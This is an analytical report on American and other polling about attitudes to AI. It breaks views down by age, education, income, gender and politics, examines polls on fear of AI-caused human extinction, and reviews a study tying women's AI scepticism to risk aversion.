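Pew's concern question is about how people feel, while its February 2026 question is about how they expect AI to affect society. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the February answers by age. The table compares them with the June figures for concern; the third column leaves out people who weren't sure.

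| Age | Negative for society | Not sure | Negative, among those with a view | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 8% | 52% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 12% | 44% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 38% | 12% | 43% | 47% |
| 65+ | 35% | 21% | 44% | 59% |

People 65 and over are the least likely to predict harm to society, even though they are at least as likely as anyone else to feel concerned. Much of this difference arises because one in five of them were unsure and gave no forecast. Among people who did give one, the three older groups are almost equally likely to predict harm. Adults under 30 are still more likely to do so, but their lead over the oldest group shrinks from 13 percentage points to 8.

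The pattern changes again when people are asked how AI will affect them personally. Adults under 30 are still the most likely to expect harm, at 37%, compared with 28% of those 65 and over. But the oldest group is the least likely to expect a benefit, at 17%, compared with 20% of the youngest and about a quarter of the people in between. Another 29% of the oldest aren't sure. The question covers the next 20 years, and the oldest respondents may find it hard to answer because they don't know if they will live that long.

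Views on the speed of AI development barely differed by age. Between 61% and 65% of each age group said it was advancing too quickly.

In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, about 80% of every generation from Gen Z to baby boomers said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Gen Z and boomers differed more on the military using AI for surveillance, which 58% of Gen Z opposed, compared with 36% of boomers. That 22-point gap may reflect attitudes to the military as much as attitudes to AI.

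In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in April 2026, voters under 30 were also more likely to think AI hurts than helps on every item, from privacy to the national economy (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Voters 65 and over were negative too, except on American competitiveness with other countries, where more of them thought AI helps.

Young women would be an interesting group to study because they belong to the more worried gender and to the age group where worry has risen most, but most polls include too few of them. NBC News (2026) interviewed 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 26% of them viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. About 16% were under 30, which suggests around 80 young women. The margin of error for a group that size is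 11 points, and a gap between young women and young men would have to exceed about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance. Accounting for weighting would raise both figures. A later NBC News poll of more than 7,000 adults is more suitable. *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (KYMA, 2026) reports that 70% of them were more worried than excited. With the same mix of ages, that poll would include over 500 women under 30, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

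### Age, generation or a change of the times

An age group's answers can change over time for several reasons. An age effect comes from growing older, regardless of when a person was born; for example, people might become more cautious as they approach retirement. A generation effect, or cohort effect, is a lasting difference between people born at different times, such as those who grew up with smartphones and those who didn't. A period effect comes from events that affect people of all ages, such as the release of a new technology or a run of alarming news.

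Pew's yearly figures are repeated cross-sections, meaning snapshots of the population at different dates. Such data can't fully separate the effects of age, birth year and survey year. Birth year is survey year minus age, so none of the three can change while the other two stay fixed.

Suppose that in some country, concern is half a point higher for each additional year of age, and that at every age it rises by 1 point per calendar year. All of these explanations fit the data perfectly:

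| Explanation | Effect of each year of age | Effect of each calendar year | Effect of being born a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing and changing times | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| Changing times and generations | 0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Ageing and generations | +1.5 | 0 | +1 |

If 30-year-olds in 2026 are 5 points more concerned about advanced AI than 30-year-olds were in 2021, the difference could come entirely from changes over those five years, entirely from the later group having been born five years later, or from any combination of the two. Interviewing more people wouldn't separate these explanations, and neither would following the same people for years, because their age and the calendar year rise together.

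Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady trends, because people age and new generations arrive slowly. Concern among all American adults rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, and it rose by similar amounts in every age band, so this was almost certainly a period effect.

The later rise among young adults also happened too fast for a new generation to explain it. Between 2024 and 2026, about a sixth of the under-30s turned 30, and new 18- and 19-year-olds took their place. If concern had stayed at 39% among the other five-sixths and every newcomer had been concerned, the total would have reached only 49%, but the actual figure was 55%. Sampling error makes the calculation imprecise, but many young people very likely changed their minds.

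A similar calculation applies to the 50-to-64 group. Between 2023 and 2026, people from the next younger group, where concern was 48%, replaced about a fifth of its members. That alone would have lowered concern from 59% to about 57%, but it fell to 47%.

Young people do seem to have responded to a recent change that largely didn't affect older people's views. Perhaps something happened between 2024 and 2026 that matters more at 22 than at 55, and the entry-level job market is an obvious candidate. If so, their concern may fade as they get established, while the next people to turn 18 become just as worried. Alternatively, these years may have made one generation permanently more distrustful of AI. The data up to 2026 fit both possibilities. These should be easier to tell apart by the mid-2030s, when most of the under-30s of 2026 will be in their thirties and a new group will be the youngest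 adults.

A single poll can't show whether a difference in worry between age groups comes from age or from generation, but the pollster's labels can make it seem to. Quinnipiac's "Gen Z" adults in 2026 were born between 1997 and 2008, so they are almost exactly the same group as Pew's 18-to-29-year-olds. Readers may still infer a generation effect from a headline about "Gen Z" and an age effect from one about "young adults."

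### What graduates worry about

With education, the direction of the gap depends mainly on the question. Income needs separate treatment, because graduates tend to earn more and it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll split its results by each:

| Answer | Degree | No degree | Income over $200,000 | Income under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
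| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 86% | 77% | 76% | 79% |
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 43% | 31% | 52% | 29% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 51% | 58% | 41% | 60% |
| AI will do more harm than good in health care | 39% | 47% | 29% | 54% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 64% | 64% | 62% | 62% |
| Can hardly ever trust information from AI | 19% | 32% | 17% | 36% |
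| AI's developers do not represent their interests | 54% | 43% | 48% | 45% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 71% | 75% | 74% |

In Quinnipiac's poll, people with a four-year degree were both more concerned and more excited about AI than people without one. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately, whereas Pew's respondents have to weigh them against each other. The two education groups were about equally likely to be "very concerned" (39% and 38%), so the whole gap in concern comes from the milder answer, "somewhat concerned". In the AI Policy Institute's poll, by contrast, women were ahead of men only in the strongest answer.

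Graduates are less likely than non-graduates to expect harm from AI in their own daily lives or in health care, and they trust its output more. But they are more critical of the people developing AI and of the government's failure to regulate it. Many graduates seem to think that AI will be useful to them while still distrusting the companies behind it. There is no gap between the two groups on AI in education, although graduates might be expected to have their strongest opinions there.

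If a little over a third of the respondents had degrees, the margin of error for a gap between graduates and others is at most about 7 points. The gap on daily life is therefore borderline, but the gaps on excitement, trust and developers' interests are clear. The gap in concern is also clear, because the margin of error is smaller when percentages are far from 50%.

### Income is a different matter

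High earners, like graduates, are more hopeful about AI, and the gap is wider by income than by education. Only 41% of people in households with over $200,000 a year expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life, compared with 60% of those in households with under $50,000. But the income gaps on questions about concern, developers' interests and regulation are 3 points or less, far too small to distinguish from chance when the richest group may include only about 140 people.

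A rough calculation shows how much of the education gap income could explain. The shares here are invented, but plausible:

| Household income | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 15% | 45% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 30% | 33% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 35% | 17% |
| Over $200,000 | 20% | 5% |

Quinnipiac's figures for the four income groups imply that, if views depended only on income, about 53% of graduates and 57% of non-graduates would expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life. That 4-point gap is around half of the actual one. The same calculation predicts that 81% of graduates and non-graduates alike would be concerned about AI, so income doesn't seem to explain why graduates are actually 9 points more likely to be concerned.

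A regression that includes both education and income would be more reliable, but adjusting for income could remove part of the effect of education, because a degree often leads to a higher income.

The income gap has also changed quickly. These are the shares expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, from Quinnipiac's two spring polls:

| Group | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
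|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 46% | 55% | +9 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 37% | 55% | +18 |
| Over $200,000 | 30% | 41% | +11 |
| Four-year degree | 36% | 51% | +15 |
| No four-year degree | 48% | 58% | +10 |

In 2025, expectations of harm fell steadily as income rose, with a gap of 29 points between the poorest and richest households. A year later the gap had narrowed to 19 points, because expectations of harm had barely changed among the poorest households but had risen in the other groups. The two middle groups were then equally likely to expect harm.

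Some of the increase may come from changes in the survey. In 2026, respondents had said how concerned they were about AI shortly before they answered this question, while in 2025 they had just gone through a list of ways to use it. The share who declined to give an opinion also fell from 18% to 11%. Neither change explains why the poorest group's result stayed the same.

In Pew's February 2026 figures, 32% of both lower-income and middle-income adults expect AI to affect them negatively, compared with 24% of upper-income adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The share expecting a positive effect rises at each income level, from 17% to 22% to 34%. Lower-income adults were also the most likely to be unsure, at 27%. As with gender, reporting only the positive answers would make lower-income adults look more pessimistic than they are.

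The Fox News poll often combines traits, which makes it hard to tell how opinion varies by age or education alone. Balara names women without a college degree among the most pessimistic groups, with 60% holding an unfavourable opinion of AI, compared with 54% of all voters. Gender alone could account for this 6-point difference, since women are generally more negative than men. Isolating education would require comparing these women with women who have degrees. The poll's income result is easier to interpret. In households with incomes of $100,000 or more, 54% of voters had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 43% of all voters.

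### The environmental exception

More educated people are more worried about AI's environmental impact. In a 2025 poll by the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), 45% of college graduates were concerned about it, compared with 25% of people who hadn't finished high school. These figures appear to count only those who were at least "very" concerned, since 41% of all respondents were, while 72% were at least somewhat concerned.

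This 20-point gap is between the most and least educated groups, so it isn't directly comparable to Quinnipiac's gaps between people with and without degrees. Graduates were only 4 points above the national figure, while the small group without a high school diploma was 16 points below it. People in that group may care less about AI's environmental impact, or they may have heard less about it.

Politics could also explain part of the difference. In the same poll, Democrats were 13 points more concerned than Republicans about AI's environmental impact, and American graduates now lean Democratic. The gap may also have changed since 2025, because concern about the issue has grown. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern rose over the following year in a poll by the institute and the Associated Press-NORC Center.

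## Who expects AI to cause human extinction

Between a quarter and three quarters of Americans in 2026 took the possibility of human extinction from AI seriously, depending on the question. The gaps between groups also vary with the question, and they differ from the gaps in general worry about AI. In 2023, young adults were the most concerned about extinction but the least worried about AI in daily life. The gender gap is wide on general questions about AI, but the little public evidence on extinction shows almost no gap.

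### From 27% to 73%

The highest figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's survey of September 2026, in which 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Respondents can be concerned about a potential threat without expecting it to materialise. Some of the 73% were also probably thinking of people misusing AI, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative.

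Politico asked over 2,000 adults in the same month about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance, including 17% who were "almost certain", while 22% saw a very small risk or none. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives the more exact figure of 63%. Both headlines describe fear, although the poll asked about likelihood. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is closer to what people answered.

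In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. "Likely" implies a higher probability than "a moderate chance", so someone who puts the risk at 15% may agree only with the second. News could also explain some of the difference. The Argument's interviews ended on June 3, while Politico published its results in mid-September, within days of an Anthropic researcher resigning and accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling on American AI companies to slow down together.

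Jain also reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues. Since 27% thought extinction likely, about 2% of voters both thought it likely and named AI. So roughly 7% of the people who expect AI to end humanity treat it as a top issue (between 4% and 11%, allowing for rounding), compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. This makes the 27% look less solid. Perhaps these voters see nothing a politician could do about the risk, or perhaps many of them hold the belief only while answering a poll.

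YouGov has approached the subject in several ways. The table includes four of its surveys along with the others: the two it ran in April 2023, YouGov (2025), and one it ran in early 2026.

| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% concerned |
| YouGov, April 2023, follow-up | 1,000 citizens | Likelihood of AI ending the human race, then concern | 44% likely, 46% concerned |
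| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,128 citizens | Up to three likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% chose AI |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | 2,177 citizens | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
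| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

These rows can't be read as a trend, because the early 2026 question was about "a technology" ending humanity and the 2023 question was about AI alone. Concern should be at least as common for the broader question, which also covers nuclear weapons, yet it was 41% in early 2026, compared with 46% in 2023. Part of the reason may be an effect that YouGov found within a single survey. When it asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, 43% were concerned, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. People picture a named cause and then rate that specific danger above the general one that includes it, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

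Results by group are much scarcer than overall results. The Argument limits its full crosstabs to paying subscribers. Landymore breaks down Politico's figures only by 2024 vote. YouGov's 2023 article covers age but not gender or education. YouGov's 2025 tables have columns for gender, age, race, party, vote, income and region, but not education, even though YouGov weights by education.

### Young and old in 2023

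YouGov ran the 2023 question twice because of how people reacted to the first result. In the original poll, respondents had just answered questions on whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether researchers should pause some AI development, and the pause question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". The follow-up poll dropped the intelligence question and moved the pause question later. It first asked about extinction from any cause, then listed nine possible causes, including AI, and asked how likely each was. The 10% who called extinction from AI impossible skipped the question about concern.

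After these changes, 46% were concerned, the same as before. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the earlier questions had no effect. Removing the mention of profound risks should have lowered concern, while a string of questions about the end of humanity could have raised it, so the two effects may have cancelled out. A small experiment in the follow-up suggests that the alarming phrase mattered little. Support for a six-month pause was 61% with the phrase and 57% without it, but only about 333 people answered each version, so the difference could easily be chance.

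In the follow-up, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. With around 200 people in each group, a gap must exceed about 10 points to be statistically significant, before allowing for weighting. The 30-point gap therefore almost certainly reflects a real difference among YouGov's panellists, and the larger poll had also shown a strong age effect. On Pew's general question that year, however, the oldest adults were the most concerned.

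Very little of the 30-point age gap seems to be specific to AI. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 62% of the under-30s and 29% of the over-65s were concerned about human extinction, almost the same figures as for AI. Young people were also more concerned about most of the possible causes, and the gap was about as wide for climate change, asteroids, an act of God, a global inability to have children and an alien invasion. Only nuclear weapons and world war worried all ages equally, perhaps because older people remember the Cold War.

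The age gap is smaller for judged likelihood than for concern, though YouGov's comparison again covers extinction from any cause, not just AI. Among adults under 30, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of those 65 and over. This 17-point gap (a d of about 0.4) compares with a 33-point gap in concern (about 0.7). The differences in likelihood also shrink when the question covers longer periods, so old and young disagree more about how soon humanity might end than about whether it eventually will. They disagree most about how much the idea troubles them. This may be partly because a 75-year-old who expects extinction in two centuries has less personal reason to worry than a 20-year-old who expects it within a decade.

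People's concern about a threat doesn't always match how likely they think it is. Among Americans, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it, presumably in part because some believers would welcome it. For AI, the two shares were nearly equal, at 44% and 46% respectively.

### Why another survey pointed the other way

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found what looks like the opposite age pattern in 2023. It asked Americans about a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and many AI researchers and company heads had signed it. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to reject it.

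YouGov asked how people felt, while Rethink Priorities asked whether they agreed with a statement about the world's priorities. Someone frightened of AI may still put another danger first, most obviously climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 49% of adults under 30 named climate change among the most likely causes of extinction, compared with 26% of those 65 and over.

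Young people were not more concerned about every threat, so a question that ranks threats against each other should not have cancelled out their extra concern about AI. About two thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons, with no difference by age. Concern about AI came close to that level among the under-30s (60%) but was far lower among the over-65s (30%). On these figures, young adults should have been the most likely to rank AI alongside nuclear weapons.

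The signatories included people who run AI companies, so some respondents may also have taken the warning as marketing. In Politico's 2026 poll, 26% of Americans thought that AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. Landymore gives no age split for that answer, so the idea that young people were more suspicious is a guess. Young adults may also have been more likely to have an opinion. A group with few undecided people can have the highest share of rejections without having the lowest share of support.

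The respondents differed too. Rethink Priorities recruits through Prolific, a website where people volunteer for paid studies. Both Prolific and YouGov's panel are opt-in. Insincere respondents, who tend to claim to be young, could have inflated concern among YouGov's under-30s, and the wide age gap in concern about alien invasion looks a little suspicious. But even if a quarter of the under-30s were bogus and all of them chose a "concerned" answer, 47% of the genuine young adults would have been concerned, still well above the 30% of the oldest group.

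Careless answering probably exaggerated YouGov's gap without creating it, and the difference in wording is the best explanation for why it conflicts with Rethink Priorities' result. The two results can both be right, because young people can reject the statement and still be afraid.

The young were still ahead two years later. In August 2025, the share choosing "robots / artificial intelligence" as one of the likeliest causes of extinction fell steadily with age:

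| Age | Chose AI as a likely cause of extinction | Felt negative about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 21% | 40% |
| 30–44 | 18% | 30% |
| 45–64 | 15% | 45% |
| 65+ | 11% | 38% |

The 10-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 8 points. General feelings about AI barely differed between these two groups, and people aged 45 to 64 were the most often negative. Thinking AI might cause human extinction therefore seems to be a separate attitude from having a low opinion of AI, rather than a stronger form of it.

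### Men and women nearly agree

In August 2025, YouGov asked the same men and women how they felt about AI in general and what they thought were the likeliest causes of human extinction. Their general feelings showed the usual gender gap, with men more likely to feel positive about AI (34% to 16%) and women more likely to feel negative (43% to 35%). But nearly equal shares of men (16%) and women (17%) chose AI as a likely cause of extinction.

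The weights in this survey imply a design effect of about 1.7, which gives the 1-point gap a margin of error of nearly 6 points. The true gap could be as much as 7 points with women ahead, or 5 points with men ahead. But the data rule out a gap as large as the one in general feelings, which has an effect size of about 0.3. If women had been that much more likely than men to choose AI, about 25% of them would have chosen it.

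A question that allows up to three choices can't measure how worried respondents are overall. Someone who finds every threat on the list twice as frightening as her neighbour does will probably pick the same three. If women are more worried than men about extinction in general, the answers would not show it, but a direct question about concern could still reveal a gender gap.

Men and women chose somewhat different threats. Men chose an asteroid more often than women did (27% to 17%), and that gap remains statistically significant after a strict correction for the dozen items on the list. Men also chose nuclear war more often (57% to 52%), though this difference is within the margin of error. In Rethink Priorities' 2024 British study, where people named threats in their own words instead of picking from a list, men also mentioned nuclear weapons more often than women did.

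Only 9% of the British respondents mentioned AI. The American figure was higher, at 16%, probably in part because the list reminded people that AI was an option. Unprompted answers show what is already on people's minds, so a person who thinks AI is quite dangerous may still write down only "nuclear war".

The Turkish study by Uğur and Dursun comes closest to measuring fear of an AI takeover. One of its nine scales covers fear of machines revolting against people, and women scored an average of 3.10 on it, compared with 2.95 for men. The p-value was .040, so a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if there were no real difference between men and women. That is below the usual 5% threshold for a single test, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the nine tests.

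Even taken at face value, the Turkish difference is tiny. The p-value and sample size imply an effect size of about 0.12, and the plausible range for the difference runs from almost nothing to 0.3 scale points. The uncorrected result is weak evidence that Turkish women fear a machine revolt slightly more than men do, and its failure to survive correction doesn't prove that there is no difference. The study's unrepresentative sample is a bigger limitation than its statistics.

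In the AI Policy Institute's poll, American men and women also answered almost identically on losing control of AI, although that question also mentioned Congress. None of these measurements is strong by itself, and they come from different countries and use quite different questions, but none shows a gender gap close to the 18 points in the institute's general question. Perhaps women's extra worry about AI is mostly about more immediate issues, such as jobs and schools, where the gaps in Maryland were widest.

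There is less evidence on education, and the closest substitute in YouGov's 2025 tables is household income. AI was chosen as a likely cause of extinction by 21% of people in households with $100,000 or more and 15% of those in households with under $50,000. The margin of error for that 6-point gap is about 8 points. The lower-income group was also more than twice as likely to answer "don't know" (14% to 6%), so the gap may have nothing to do with views on AI.

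### Could politics be creating the gaps?

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction from AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has since risen from 42% to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a change of more than about 10 points, so the 19-point rise is very probably real. The 1-point drop among conservatives could easily be due to chance.

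The timing of the shift is unclear. Given a list of feelings about advances in AI, 47% of Americans chose "concerned" in both March 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). But this is a different question, and the figures cover all Americans, so they could easily miss a change among liberals.

National politics may have contributed. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development and that 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of the issue. Liberals who distrust Trump might have become more suspicious of a technology whose development he defends. This is one of several possible explanations, and the polls don't test it.

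Women and young adults in the United States are more likely than men and older people to be liberal or to vote Democratic. The AI Policy Institute's sample was an extreme case, with women making up 64% of Democrats, 47% of Republicans and 44% of independents. Once liberals became more concerned than conservatives, any group with more liberals would tend to look more concerned, even if its members were no more concerned than other people with the same politics. Statisticians call this confounding, where a third trait, here political outlook, is linked to both the group and the answer.

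An example shows how much this could matter. The figures for liberals and conservatives are YouGov's, while the rest are invented:

| | Share of women | Share of men | Concerned in 2023 | Concerned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 35% | 25% | 42% | 61% |
| Moderate | 35% | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| Conservative | 30% | 40% | 45% | 44% |

If men and women with the same politics gave the same answers, 43.6% of women and 43.9% of men would have been concerned in 2023, and 52.8% of women and 51.1% of men in 2026. These figures come from multiplying each political group's share of women or men by that group's level of concern and adding up the results. In this example, a gender gap appears by 2026 even though gender itself has no effect on anyone's answer.

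Political differences alone would produce only a small gender gap, of under 2 points. This gap equals the difference in political make-up between women and men multiplied by the difference in concern between liberals and conservatives, here 10% of 17 points. For politics alone to produce a 10-point gap, the share of liberals would have to be about 59 points higher among women than among men, and the share of conservatives correspondingly lower, which is a wider divide than exists in any country.

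YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September. In the AI Policy Institute's lopsided sample, about 44% of women and 27% of men were Democrats. Repeating the calculation with these real figures gives a gender gap of 2 or 3 points, similar to the earlier result. Party could explain a modest part of the gender gap in general worry, but most of that gap must come from something else.

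Political differences explain little of the age gap. In April 2023, young adults were already twice as concerned about extinction as the oldest adults, while liberals were, if anything, slightly less concerned than conservatives. Because young people were more liberal, politics would have narrowed the age gap a little that year. By 2026 it would have widened the gap, but again by only a few points.

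These calculations assume that concern rose equally among liberal women and liberal men, which may not be true. If it jumped among the women and stayed flat among the men, a wide gender gap would have opened among liberals, and counting liberals would not reveal it. Checking this requires splitting the answers by both gender and politics. In a poll of 1,000 people, with perhaps 170 liberal women and 130 liberal men, the gap between them would have to exceed 11 points to be distinguishable from sampling error, even before allowing for the survey weights. YouGov could detect smaller gaps by pooling several polls.

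The usual remedy is to adjust for party in a regression, which is fairly safe here as long as worry about AI doesn't change people's party. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI, so probably few have switched parties over it.

The direction of the political gap also varies. In early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, according to YouGov. In Politico's poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. But the two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain", so Harris voters' lead comes from the milder answers. If they had been more alarmed across the whole scale, they would also have led on "almost certain", by about 7 points.

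On YouGov's 2025 question about the most likely causes of human extinction, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. The difference is within the margin of error, but a plausible cause is that 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. If Democrats choose AI less often, the higher share of Democrats among women lowers the women's figure. With the AI Policy Institute's party mix, the effect would be about 1 point, enough to reduce a true gender gap of 2 points to the 1 point that YouGov found.

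## Does a general dislike of risk explain the gender gap?

Perhaps women worry more about AI because they are warier of risk in general. Economists call people risk-averse if they prefer a guaranteed outcome to a gamble with the same average payoff. For example, a risk-averse person would choose $1,000 over a coin toss for $2,000. If more women than men are risk-averse, and if AI looks like a gamble, women could worry more about AI even if they know and believe the same things about it as men.

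Researchers can use surveys to test whether a general dislike of risk explains the gender gap. If it does, women should be more worried than men about most hazards, not just AI. The gap should be smaller between men and women with the same attitude to risk, and it should disappear when the outcome is certain, because there is then no risk.

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues outlined a study that tests the last two predictions in *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*. They published the full study in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026 as *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence*. The study surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians. According to Caltech, where one author works, YouGov collected the data from an opt-in panel in November 2023.

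### Half a point on a scale of 0 to 10

Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* reports that women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. Both averages are slightly below the midpoint of 5, so women on average did not quite agree that the risks were greater.

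The women's average is 11% higher than the men's, since 4.87 divided by 4.38 is 1.11. Some news reports misinterpreted this as a difference in how many women and men agreed. Ulea (2026), in *Women are more sceptical of AI than men*, writes that women were about 11% "more likely" than men to say that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and Northeastern University, where Magistro works, describes the result similarly. But "more likely" compares the shares of women and men who agreed, which can't be calculated from the two averages alone. If the answers followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5, about 40% of women and 33% of men would have answered 6 or higher, making women 22% more likely to agree.

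Even the correct version, "11% higher", depends on the arbitrary choice to start the scale at 0. If the same answers had been numbered from 1 to 11, the averages would have been 5.87 for women and 5.38 for men, a difference of 9%. It is clearer to say that the gap was half a point on a scale of 0 to 10. Standard deviations on such scales are often between 2.5 and 3, which would make the effect size just under 0.2. That is smaller than the 0.3 or so in Pew's February 2026 survey, though the questions differ. The half-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because with about 1,500 men and 1,500 women the margin of error would be roughly 0.2 points before allowing for weighting.

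Magistro told Northeastern that the gap is about as large as the one in attitudes to trade, where women are more protectionist than men, partly because of risk. The same team had already compared attitudes to automation and offshoring in a survey of ten advanced economies. The similar gap on trade fits the idea that women are warier of many risks, including AI, at least where jobs are at stake.

### No gap among the gamblers

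To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers offered respondents a choice between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. More women than men took the $1,000. Among people who preferred the gamble, men and women rated the risks of AI about equally. The gender gap appeared only among those who took the $1,000.

This result doesn't quite fit the simplest version of the hypothesis, although it looks like strong support. If women rated AI as riskier only because more of them are risk-averse, the gap should disappear in both groups, since everyone within a group gave the same answer to the lottery question. But the gap remained among the risk-averse, who included most of the women if they answered as people usually do.

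The gender difference in risk aversion would also have to be very large to produce the whole 0.49-point gap by itself. If women chose the certain $1,000 ten percentage points more often than men, people who chose it would have to rate AI 4.9 points riskier than people who gambled, nearly half the scale, because 10% of 4.9 is 0.49. Even if women chose it 20 percentage points more often, the two groups' ratings would have to differ by about 2.5 points.

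A general dislike of risk could still explain the gender gap, because the lottery question sorts people into only two groups. The risk-averse group includes both people who would switch to the gamble if the certain payment fell to $950 and people who would still refuse the gamble at $300. If more of the risk-averse women are at the cautious end of this range, their greater risk aversion could explain why they worry more about AI than risk-averse men do. Testing this would take several lottery questions with different payments.

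There may also be a gender gap among respondents who chose the gamble, even though none was found. If a quarter of respondents chose it, that group included about 380 men and 380 women, and the margin of error for a gender gap in their ratings would be at least 0.36 points. A real gap of 0.3 points could easily have gone undetected.

Careless answers may also have hidden some of the gender gap among people who chose the gamble. Suppose that 80% of genuine respondents of both sexes prefer the certain $1,000, and that 25% of the men and 15% of the women are answering at random. Random responders would choose the gamble half the time, so they would make up about 45% of the men who chose it and 31% of the women. Their ratings of AI would average about 5 regardless of gender, which would cut a genuine gap of half a point among gamblers roughly in half. YouGov's panel may well be better than this,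 and the researchers' regression takes account of whether respondents passed a check on the experimental scenario, which should identify some of the careless ones.

### Guaranteed jobs and uncertain jobs

The study also included a preregistered experiment. Participants read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers varied the probability, from 100% down to 30%, that adopting it would have a net positive effect on the company's workforce (Hedrih, 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*). Participants then rated their support for adoption on a five-point scale.

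When the company was certain to gain jobs, men and women were about equally supportive. When the chance of job gains was 30%, men's support averaged 2.98 and women's 2.63. On a separate question about government intervention, women's support for regulation grew as job losses became more likely, while men's hardly changed, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*.

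Of these factors, the researchers randomly assigned only the probability of job gains, so the experiment shows that a lower chance of job gains reduces support for AI, and that it reduces women's support more. They didn't assign gender or attitudes to risk, so the lottery result is a correlation, as are the results for education and occupation. People who gamble may also be younger, richer or more interested in technology, and any of these could affect how they see AI.

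Lowering the chance of job gains from 100% to 30% in the experiment made the prospect worse as well as more uncertain, because it left a 70% chance of no gain or a loss. Women may dislike uncertainty more than men do, or they may object more to job cuts. The experiment therefore doesn't establish what Magistro told Northeastern, that "it really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty."

A simple model shows that the second explanation is enough. Suppose that people weigh the two possible results by their probabilities, without any dislike of uncertainty:

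support = p × (support if jobs will certainly grow) + (1 − p) × (support if they certainly won't)

Here p is the chance of a net gain. If men and women feel the same about certain growth, but women's support in the case of certain failure is half a point lower, the gender gap is 0.5 × (1 − p). At p = 0.3 that comes to 0.35, the gap in the experiment. In the alternative model, the gap depends only on uncertainty, as measured by p × (1 − p), which is greatest when the odds are even. This table compares the gaps the two models predict if both are made to match the results at 100% and 30%:

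| Chance of net job gain | Gap if women mind a bad result more | Gap if women mind uncertainty more |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 |

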